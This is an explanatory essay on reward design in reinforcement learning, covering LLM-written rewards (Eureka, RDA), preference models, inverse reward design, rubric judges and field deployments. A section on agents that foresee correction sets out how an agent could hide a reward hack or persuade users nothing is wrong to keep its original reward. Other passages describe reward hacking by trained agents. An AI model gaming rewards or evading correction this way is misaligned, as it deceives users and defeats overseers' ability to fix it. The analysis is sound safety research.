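Eureka, a system from 2023, automated this trial and error. It takes a description of the task and the simulator's code. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it, a language model writes several reward functions as short programs, and the system trains an agent with each one. The system scores the agents and keeps the best reward function. The model then receives data on how each part of that function changed during training and writes improved versions.

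In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. One agent trained on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, although they differed only in their rewards.

Researchers call the search a reward design problem. In simplified form:

best reward function = the R that maximises F(policy trained with R)

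F is the fitness function, which scores the finished policy. A reward for picking up a cube might include points for moving the gripper closer, touching the cube and lifting it, while F is the share of attempts in which the robot picks it up. The search can find a reward that is much easier to learn from than F, but somebody has to supply F first. To use Eureka, the climate agent's designers would need a score for how well each policy had served the country, and finding that score is most of their problem.

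Newer systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the reward functions in a tree, so that the language model can return to a promising earlier version or borrow parts from other branches. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a store of named reward components, such as one for balance and one for speed, and goes back to the previous store if a round of changes makes the results worse. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat earlier methods by 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on object-handling tasks. Both systems still need a fitness function.

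In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) consider Eureka's main limitation to be its need for a predefined measure of success. Their system uses a language model to work out that measure from a written description of the task. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average reward function failed, so they had to run the system several times to find a good one.

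*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that uses a model that can watch videos. RDA splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a part for each. After training, the model watches videos of the agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

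One instruction required a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. A robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. In the RDA run, the robot at first leaned on the package with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact reading of whichever hand was pressing less, so the robot got no reward for moving the package if either hand came off it. The robot had been getting the package to the target since early in the search, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

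The table shows average results on 12 tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table.

| Reward function | Success rate | Score for following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, otherwise 0 | 17% | 0.28 |
| Detailed reward written by people | 74% | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 |

This comes close to testing whether the reward was the bottleneck. The agents used the same learning algorithm, success was measured by the benchmark rather than the reward, and changing the reward raised the success rate from 17% to 90%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because RDA trained 20 agents per task to find its best reward and could continue training from an earlier agent. Even so, the gap between the first two rows is hard to explain except by the reward. The search depended on a fast simulator and an automatic check for success, and most work outside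 games has neither.

The choice of search method may matter less than individual papers suggest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed about as well as one another. The paper also tested 30 design choices, including some it introduced, and only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing gains, probably because most of these reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

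### From stated objectives to weights

A method that starts from people's goals might help where nobody has a fitness function. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) derive the reward from a written task description in three steps.

The designer first lists the objectives, then keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are goals in themselves. For example, a driver wants to avoid traffic and roadworks to save time, so the reward should measure the trip's duration in seconds, not the traffic.

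This step alone could remove the share-price term from the climate agent's reward before anyone had to choose its weight. A minister who is asked why fossil-fuel share prices should rise might answer that pension funds own the shares and that the companies employ many people. The goals are then retirement income and jobs, which the government can measure directly. A pension fund that also owns wind farms might do well even if its oil shares fall.

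The designer then decides which measurements to include, using a diagram of what causes what. A measurement can be left out if the reward already includes everything that directly causes it. For example, if a country's emissions came only from burning coal, oil and gas, measuring how much of each was burned would make it unnecessary to measure emissions. Shi and Knox give an algorithm that finds the cheapest set of measurements, but it assumes the diagram is correct. If the designer forgets that cement plants also emit CO2, the reward will leave out those emissions. Surrogate outcomes in medicine have the same weakness.

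The last step is to set the weights by asking people to compare hypothetical outcomes. Suppose the climate reward again gives a weight of w to the percentage cut in emissions and 1 − w to the percentage change in share prices. Someone who would accept a 10% fall in share prices for a 10% cut in emissions must have a w above 0.5. The next question can split the remaining range at 0.75. If each question halves the range, seven answers narrow w to a range of less than 0.01. With more measurements, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

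Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because the method skips any question that earlier answers have settled. This is efficient, but it can hide a mistake. Among the plans A, B2 and C, for example, B2 is the compromise that no weighted sum selects. A person who prefers B2 to both of the others starts by choosing B2 over A, which implies that w is above 0.54. For any such w, a weighted sum ranks C above B2. The method therefore skips the choice between B2 and C, and the finished reward favours C even though the person prefers B2.

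A designer could check whether a weighted sum is the right kind of rule for the reward by asking people a few questions whose answers the method already predicts with confidence. If those predictions are often wrong, the reward needs a different kind of rule.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In preference training, people compare real outcomes, such as two chatbot answers or two videos of a robot, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This method doesn't need a list of measurements, because the reward model can be a neural network that takes the text or video directly as input.

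Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if X scores 1 point more, and 95% if X scores 3 points more. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability.

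Suppose the reward model gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of 2, so it predicts a 27% chance that a person will choose X. If the person chooses X, training raises X's score and lowers Y's in proportion to the error, which is 0.73. If the model had given X a 95% chance, the error would have been only 0.05, and the changes would have been smaller.

After many comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices. If 80% of people choose X over Y, the odds are 4 to 1, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If 60% choose Y over Z, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. The gaps add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that 86% of people will choose X over Z, even if nobody has compared them. It can therefore score outcomes that no rater has seen.

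The formula sets the reward gap between two outcomes by how consistently people prefer one, so the gap can badly misrepresent how much better that outcome is. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the gap is 4.60. If 60% prefer an answer with sound medical advice to a fluent one with a subtle error, the gap is 0.41. The reward model then treats the spelling mistake as 11 times as important as the medical error, because the spelling mistake is easier to see. Disagreement among raters is another problem, because the model will average over people with different aims.

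The developer then trains the agent to raise the reward model's score. In the online version, people compare examples of the agent's new behaviour, the developer uses their choices to update the reward model, and the cycle repeats. These new comparisons can correct errors in the reward model that the agent has begun to exploit. If the reward model stays fixed, too much optimisation against it lowers the true score.

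Bad behaviour during this cycle can do real harm. A hospital can't give patients poor insulin doses so that raters can compare the results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by asking about imagined outcomes. In their system, EARS, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in a critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. One pair might compare fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. EARS picks the pairs whose answers it can predict least well and fits weights to the choices.

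To test EARS, the researchers started from known reward functions and measured how closely the learned rewards' rankings of 500 simulated outcomes matched the true rankings. In one test, a language model received a realistic written description of the goal, which was to give a diabetes patient insulin while minimising health risks. When the model wrote the reward function directly, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.27. When it instead used the description to choose between imagined outcomes, and EARS fitted the weights, the correlation was 0.85. A far more detailed description did not help the direct method, and its correlation was 0.21.

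The same kind of model was therefore much better at comparing outcomes than at choosing weights, at least on this task. But on one of the highway traffic tests, EARS did worse than writing the reward directly.

No people made these comparisons. The labels came from the known reward functions or from the language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason meaningfully about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. People also need to see the list of features before the comparisons begin. If neither language model mentions schools when discussing a lockdown, no comparison will include lost schooling and the reward will give it no weight, unless someone who cares about schools notices the omission and adds it.

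### Treating a written reward as evidence

Preference training learns from choices between outcomes, while inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) learns from a designer's choice of reward function. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it. Given that reward, the environment the designer had in mind, and a range of possible goals, the method considers how likely the designer would have been to write the reward if they had each goal.

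Suppose the climate agent's designers test it in a simulator where factories can't move, and reward it for cutting national emissions. They might want to lower national emissions or world emissions. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the simulator, so the designers could have written this reward in either case. If the two goals seemed equally likely before, they still do. A goal of raising emissions is now very unlikely, because hardly anyone with that goal would have written this reward.

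The agent then finds that it can move a steelworks abroad. This would cut national emissions by 10 million tonnes but raise world emissions by 2 million, because the foreign plant would be dirtier. An agent that takes its reward literally would move the steelworks. An agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be cutting national or world emissions would expect an average gain of 4 million tonnes, so it may move the steelworks too. It would leave the steelworks alone, or ask first, only if its designers had also made it cautious when possible goals conflict.

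The results from Hungry Thirsty support the basic idea. Booth and colleagues note that many of the rewards worked in some layouts but not others, as we'd expect if people write a reward with particular situations in mind. An agent designed to account for this would rely less on the reward when the food was unusually far from the water.

The difficult part is choosing which possible goals to list. If the list leaves out world emissions, the agent has no reason to hesitate over the steelworks. But if it includes every goal anyone could have, almost any action will look harmful under one of them, and a cautious agent will do nothing.

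### Rubrics and model judges

For many tasks, people can recognise good work but can't write a formula for it. A doctor can tell whether a reply to a worried parent is sound, but nobody can read every reply a language model produces during training. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper, proposed having a model grade each reply against a checklist for that question and using the grade as the reward.

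Suppose a parent asks about a young baby with a fever. A doctor writes four weighted criteria, and a judge model checks each reply against them. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by 12.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical help | 5 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's exact age | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature properly | 3 | No | Yes |
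| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Reply Y gets a higher reward even though it leaves out the most important advice. The doctor could fix this by raising the first weight, or by giving zero reward to any reply that fails the first criterion. RDA made the second kind of change when it stopped rewarding the robot for moving the package without both hands on it. Such mistakes are easier to find in a rubric than in a reward model, because the doctor can see which criterion gave Y its points.

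RDA's list of subtasks works much like a rubric. To measure what the video judge contributed, Lee and colleagues compared the system with and without it on two tasks, one of which was delivering the package. Adding the judge raised the average success rate from 55% to 83%. They used the benchmark's definition of success, so the improvement doesn't depend on the judge's assessments.

The scores for following instructions are less certain. On four difficult humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's 42%. GPT-4.1 produced the final scores by rating videos against the written instructions, and RDA's internal judge was GPT-5, another OpenAI model. If both models fail to detect the same faults, RDA may remove only the faults that GPT-4.1 detects.

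In a small check for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Some of what matters in those tasks is hard to see on video. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers suspect that a model will also struggle to judge what people can't see.

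The low correlations don't prove the people were wrong, because the benchmark's scores were faulty too. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the maximum reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple control programs for hopping backwards or rocking in place, and these earned similar rewards. The benchmark's designers had made the same kind of mistake as the judges, by rewarding something that usually goes with walking.

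Giving a judge better information can help. The researchers built a method, ERA-U, whose judge receives numerical readings from the simulator as well as the video. ERA-U has no access to the benchmark's score, but it beat every method they tested that does, except REvolve and ERA-S, a version of ERA-U that uses the benchmark's reward instead of the judge to choose between candidates. ERA-S came first, which isn't surprising, since the comparison also used benchmark scores.

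These experiments show that judges make mistakes, but they provide less evidence about whether agents will learn to exploit those mistakes. RDA's judge only chooses between reward functions, at most 40 for each humanoid task, and the robot never trains directly on the judge's scores. With rubric rewards, every answer the judge overrates makes similar answers more likely. A judge accurate enough to choose between a few dozen candidates may therefore fail as a reward for training. Similarly, the rare bug in the earlier example did little harm until the program had many answers to choose from.

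People have to write the instruction or criteria and check that the judge can see what these describe. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, a model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and it gave no useful warning of this. The researchers discovered the problem by watching the videos themselves, then recorded them again from a better angle.

### Adjusting a mixture of measured signals

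Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward relies on grounded signals (measurements from the environment) instead of judges, because a judge can reward only what it already believes to be good. The agent learns to raise the current reward, and the user's feedback changes how the reward combines the measurements, perhaps only once in thousands of steps.

Suppose a fitness agent starts out earning one point for every thousand steps the user walks and one for every hour they sleep. It learns that suggesting late-evening runs adds 4,000 steps a day but cuts sleep by an hour, for a net gain of 4 − 1 = 3 points. After three weeks, the user reports feeling exhausted. The upper level raises the value of an hour's sleep to five points, so the evening runs now give a net loss of one point, and the agent stops suggesting them. The user didn't have to choose a weight or know that the runs caused the exhaustion.

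The upper level had to infer that lack of sleep caused the exhaustion, not a cold or a bad week at work. Because it can learn only from the user's reports, this is a credit assignment problem with very little data. The method should work best when feedback is frequent and the system has learned from other users which signals tend to matter.

### When an agent can foresee the correction

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the agent can raise the measurements without helping the user. For example, it could get someone to strap the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, which would record a huge number of steps while the user sat on the sofa. Measuring consequences in the world doesn't prevent this, because the tracker measures movement rather than the fitness the user wants.

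Silver answers such worries by saying that people would show signs of distress and the system would adapt its reward in response. This seems right in the paint-shaker case. The user notices within days that the step count is absurd and complains, and the upper level stops relying on the tracker. Little harm is done, and the next reward is better. Human designers already repair faulty rewards this way, and Silver's proposal would make the repairs faster and more routine.

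Byrnes's deeper objection is that a capable agent may resist correction. Suppose the shaker earns the agent 50 points a day and honest coaching earns 10. If the user discovers the shaker after a week and the system then changes the reward, the agent coaches honestly for the rest of the year and gets 7 × 50 + 358 × 10 = 3,930 points by its original reward. If the user never finds out, it gets 365 × 50 = 18,250. An agent that can predict this and still values outcomes by its original reward does better by hiding the shaker or persuading the user that nothing is wrong.

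This becomes a danger only if the agent understands that complaints lead to changes in its reward, plans far enough ahead for those changes to matter, and can influence what the user sees or reports. The bicycle agent that rode in circles had none of these abilities, so its designers could watch it and fix the reward. Silver's answer relies on agents remaining unable to interfere with complaints, or at least on people noticing problems before an agent can stop them from complaining. Byrnes assumes an agent that models its users and its own training well enough to interfere.

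A designer could remove the incentive to avoid correction by making the agent care only about the next few minutes. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years, which is long enough for an agent to gain reward by avoiding a correction. Subtracting reward for signs of distress doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent can then gain reward by suppressing the signs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regularly updated rewards doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that the agent won't stop people from making the updates.

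The two positions are compatible for today's weaker systems, where adapting the reward is a sensible way to find mistakes. They differ on whether the method will keep working as agents improve. Success with a fitness coach that can't plan to deceive would not answer that question.

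## What working systems outside games show about the bottleneck

Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control cooling plants, a fusion experiment and robot arms. These systems differ a good deal in who wrote the reward, how quickly it arrived, whether anyone disputed it, and what took the most work.

### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran two chiller plants, which cool the water used to air-condition large buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose settings such as the target water temperature, and its reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

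For three months at each site, the agent and the building's usual controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that the agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as good evidence for commercial cooling, but notes that two field experiments are not a lasting rollout.

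The cooling agent's reward was based on measured energy use, and nobody disputed that using less energy was better. But an agent rewarded only for saving energy would do best by switching the cooling off. The engineers therefore had to write down everything else that mattered, as 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they had never had to list all the rules in advance. Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action, and others ruled out choices that the usual controller made. The team considered replacing the limits on sensor readings with penalties, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be.

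Whether this supports the bottleneck claim depends on whether the limits count as part of the reward. The energy term was trivial to write, but the limits also express what people want from the building, and agreeing on them was slow. Specifying the goal was a large part of the job if reward design includes the limits; otherwise, constraints are a separate bottleneck.

Data was the other big problem, and no change to the reward would have solved it. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants and less than a year of records from the usual controller, which followed fixed rules and often made the same choices. A neural network trained on those records learned to predict energy use from the conditions alone, regardless of the agent's actions. The team fixed this partly by selecting the network's inputs by hand and partly by training only on records from the agent's own experiments, although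 the usual controller had produced about ten times as many.

The feedback was fast partly because the team left out the slow decisions. The order in which chillers take turns has effects over several weeks, so the agent didn't control it. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because a plant must not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. The climate agent's designers can't do this, because the slow decisions are the ones that matter. They also have no equivalent of a facility manager to settle what counts as too warm.

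### Holding a plasma in shape

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained agents to control TCV, a tokamak. Tokamaks are ring-shaped machines for fusion power research that hold very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Each agent read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages on 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator, usually in one to three days with 5,000 copies running at once, and then controlled the real machine without further training.

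The designers wrote a separate reward for each experiment. At every step, the simulator compared quantities such as the plasma's current and shape with their targets and turned each error into a score between 0 and 1. A formula then combined the scores into one number. If the agent pushed the plasma into a forbidden state, the run ended with a large negative reward.

In one test on the real machine, the agent had to keep the shape within 2 centimetres of its target and the current within 5 kiloamperes. Its typical errors were 0.75 centimetres and 0.62 kiloamperes. Another agent kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200-millisecond experiment. The researchers thought existing methods could probably do this too, but only with a great deal of design work.

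Degrave and colleagues advise specifying as little as possible in the reward, and one of their results shows why. When they rewarded an agent only for the plasma's position and current, it chose a less elongated shape, which removed a troublesome instability. The incomplete reward did no harm because the designers had no preference about the shape.

Their summary of what the project required lists an accurate simulator, realistic models of the sensors and power supplies, an algorithm that learns from little data, and very fast code, but not the reward. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) later set out to make the method more accurate in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. The first of the three drawbacks they named was the difficulty of specifying a reward. The other two were persistent small errors and long training times.

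Tracey and colleagues combined the scores with a formula that emphasises the worst one. For two equally weighted scores, x₁ and x₂, it is:

reward = (x₁·e^(αx₁) + x₂·e^(αx₂)) / (e^(αx₁) + e^(αx₂))

With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6. With α = −5 they give about 0.33, and the agent gains most by improving the weaker score. But raising the better score from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the reward slightly, to 0.32. Few designers would want that, and it is easy to miss in a formula that looks reasonable.

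The researchers also varied how strict the scores were. The original reward gave full marks for any error below a small threshold. The stricter one gave full marks only for zero error, and marks fell twice as quickly. They tried both in simulation on a hard task, in which the agent had to bring together two points in the magnetic field called X-points.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
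|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Original reward, then more training with it | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Original reward, then more training with the stricter one | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Stricter reward from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 | 6.14 |

Extra training alone reduced the X-point error by 19%, while extra training with a stricter reward reduced it by 57%. The algorithm and simulator stayed the same, so on this measure the reward was limiting the agent. These figures are averages of five runs, and the runs with the original reward varied a lot. But the stricter reward ruined training when the agent had it from the beginning, because it was in effect a sparse reward for an agent far from the target. The best reward therefore depends on what the agent can already do.

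The other two drawbacks needed different remedies. The team reduced the persistent error in the current by adding the average error so far to the agent's inputs. Training became at least three times faster with methods such as starting some simulated runs partway through the experiment. For this one machine, the reward limited precision, missing information caused the persistent error, and the slow simulator limited how quickly anyone could try new ideas.

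These causes are not always easy to separate. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they used rewards and ended episodes early to keep the agent away from those conditions. They did the same for coil currents near zero, where the real power supplies could get stuck. A count of reward changes would include these as reward design, although they compensated for problems with the simulator and the hardware. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) has since extended the method from TCV to a second tokamak.

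### Robots that practise on real objects

Robots handling everyday objects have no energy meter to supply a reward, but some now work very reliably. *RL-100* (2025) reports a system that succeeded in all 1,000 trials on eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and unscrewing. The system also ran for more than seven hours in a shopping mall without failing. The paper lists resetting the scene and recovering from mistakes as the remaining bottlenecks, which still take people's time. For example, somebody has to unfold the towel after each attempt at folding it.

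*RoboLongR* (2026) tests the reward more directly. It compared a new way of learning a reward model from demonstrations with an older one, ReWiND, on four tasks such as putting an object in a drawer and closing it. Both groups of robots had the same ten demonstrations per task and the same amount of practice. A person who didn't know which method each robot had used then judged the results from video. The robots with the new reward succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, and those with ReWiND in 10 of 40.

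A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, and the new method did better on all four tasks. This is half of a fair test of the bottleneck claim. The other half would be to keep the older reward and measure how much more data it takes to reach 23 successes. If five more demonstrations were enough, a company might reasonably buy them and leave the reward unchanged.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

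Driving is much harder to score than cooling because a good trip has to be safe, quick, legal and comfortable, and because it affects pedestrians and other drivers who have no say in the design. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers on training driving agents, ten of them in detail, and devised eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

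| Check | What it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how to drive, not only for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
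| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No disasters, but one car always steered for the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns or costs nothing | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Example: penalties for collisions and for repairs |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
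| Incomplete description | Leaving out the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a step | 9 of 10 papers |

For the third check, suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway loses 900. An agent that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 points, the same as staying parked. It drives nine full trips and one half trip for every crash, or 95 kilometres. This reward therefore favours driving over staying parked for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would take a penalty of about 10 million points.

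Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine reward functions that allowed it. They compared the results with rough estimates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, including drunk ones. Even under the strictest reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenagers would have counted as acceptable.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. A new agent crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 10 million points it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The tokamak results give mixed support to the second idea. Switching to a stricter reward after a first round of training worked well on the hard task, but tightening the reward gradually during training did not significantly improve results on an easier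 one.

The audit shows that experts often write and publish faulty rewards, but it can't show how well the cars would have driven with better ones. It covers research papers up to 2021, not cars on public roads, and one of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

### Why successful cases can mislead

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a study for the Bled eConference, Philipp Back examined two business projects to find what successful ones have in common. One cools Google's data centres, and the other is a JPMorgan system that splits large share orders into smaller ones to get a better price. He concluded that reinforcement learning works best when engineers can simulate the problem, that they must be able to express the behaviour they want as a reward, and that they often need safety constraints. The reward was simple in both projects, since Google wanted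 to use less energy and JPMorgan wanted to trade more cheaply.

The second conclusion fits the bottleneck claim, but the evidence is thin. Back relied on public material because neither company would say more about its system in interviews, and he had to assume that Google used a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used a different method called predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who describe Google's algorithm as similar to theirs, had no simulator, so a simulator is not essential, though the lack of one made their work much harder.

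Studying only successes also doesn't show whether failed projects had simple rewards too. Engineers tend to pick problems with an obvious reward, so successful projects will usually have one, whether or not it helped them succeed. A working system whose designers spent little time on the reward is only weak evidence against the bottleneck claim, because they may have avoided every problem where the reward would have been hard to design.

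Industrial energy systems are a better test of whether the reward is the only obstacle, because energy use provides a natural reward there too. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployment, which suggests that there are other obstacles. It notes that these systems are usually more complex than those in buildings and have stricter safety requirements.

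### Rival bottlenecks

Back organised his study around nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester identified in 2019. The right-hand column illustrates each one with a system mentioned so far.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning from old records | Sepsis records show only the doses that doctors chose |
| Learning from few trials on the real system | A cooling plant provides about 300 records a day |
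| Too many possible actions | The cooling agent scored up to 100,000 combinations of settings for each decision |
| Safety constraints | A plasma can become unstable within milliseconds |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Cooling equipment gets dirty and its sensors drift |
| Designing the reward | A driving reward has to cover safety, speed, comfort and the law |
| Operators who want explanations | Luo and colleagues avoided discounting because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand |
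| Decisions in real time | The tokamak agent had 50 millionths of a second for each decision |
| Long or unknown delays | Natural variation can hide a cut in CO2 emissions for decades |

Reward design is only one of nine items, but a list doesn't show how much each one matters. A better reward also makes some of the others easier. For instance, an agent can learn from fewer trials if its reward is denser. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, concentrates on two problems that have little to do with the reward. An agent often can't collect enough experience from any one person, and conditions change so much that its designers may have to redesign and re-release it.

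AI researcher Shunyu Yao suggested a different bottleneck, the agent's prior knowledge, in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and prior knowledge. He writes that researchers focused on the algorithm for decades, but that prior knowledge may matter most, and that language models got theirs from human text rather than reinforcement learning. The experiments with mazes and FlowFree fit this view, since the reward helped much more on the puzzle that the model could already partly solve.

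Robots have no comparable store of text to learn from. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes his field as "science rich and data poor". He expects robots to follow the path of language models, with a long phase of imitating people and then reinforcement learning. He thinks imitation alone won't make them reliable, because people can't keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task. He is confident that the reinforcement learning will happen in simulators based on the real world. On this account, robots need data first and then good simulators. They still need a reward, but he doesn't treat it as the bottleneck.

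Two recent factory projects show how much the need for data varies. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a Siemens robot that puts a transparent bag of accessories into a box. The team started with a pretrained model and repeatedly collected data, fine-tuned and tested it, accumulating 2,535 recorded attempts, or about ten hours. On an electric-motor production line, the robots in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) needed less than 20 minutes of real data per task. They learned some tasks by imitating people, who also showed them how to recover from mistakes.

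Imitation needs no reward function, so these projects could be evidence for or against the view that reward design is the bottleneck. If demonstrations are enough, the lack of a reward function was never what held the robots back. But engineers may have chosen imitation because nobody could write a good reward function for packing a bag neatly, in which case they avoided the bottleneck by collecting demonstrations.

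A robot can also improve a great deal while the definition of success stays the same. Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, learned to play through reinforcement learning, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). In April 2025 it could beat elite players but not professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had won matches against seven ranked professionals under official rules. The rules of table tennis hadn't changed, although Sony may have changed the reward it used in training.

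### Mathematics, research and persuasion

If rewards are the main limit, AI should improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as the verifier's law predicts. Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, fits this prediction well. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

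The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in the meantime and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Across all of FrontierMath, the corrections affected 42% of problems. But even if the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and every fault had hidden a correct answer, the first score would still have been below 50%, so most of the improvement must be real.

Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The same agents did the engineering and the research, so a difference in general ability can't explain why the engineering went better. Engineering can be checked quickly because code either runs or fails, but judging whether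 a result is worth publishing takes an expert.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Engineering may also be easier than research, or more common in the text that models learn from. The contrast with mathematics has the same weakness on a larger scale. Besides having checkable answers, mathematics problems are short, easy to retry, and similar to many others with published solutions, while research projects are long and expensive to repeat. A shortage of data, poor exploration and slow feedback would each produce the same pattern as a shortage of good rewards.

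Persuasion looks like a counterexample. No program can check whether an argument will convince somebody. Yet in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

But a donation is easy to measure, because it arrives within minutes of the conversation and nobody disputes the amount. A developer can also run thousands of conversations at once. Persuasion therefore meets most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task, even though it depends on human judgement. The result supports the bottleneck claim if developers trained the systems on donations or measured changes of opinion, but counts against it if the systems learned to persuade from human text alone. Ordinary preference training is an intermediate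 case, because people may prefer answers they find convincing.

Comparing finished systems with human experts can't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could find out by training one copy of a model on donations and another on unrelated tasks, then measuring how much more money the first one raises. They would also need to check what it said to donors, because a misleading appeal that raised £20 would earn the same reward as an honest one that raised £20.
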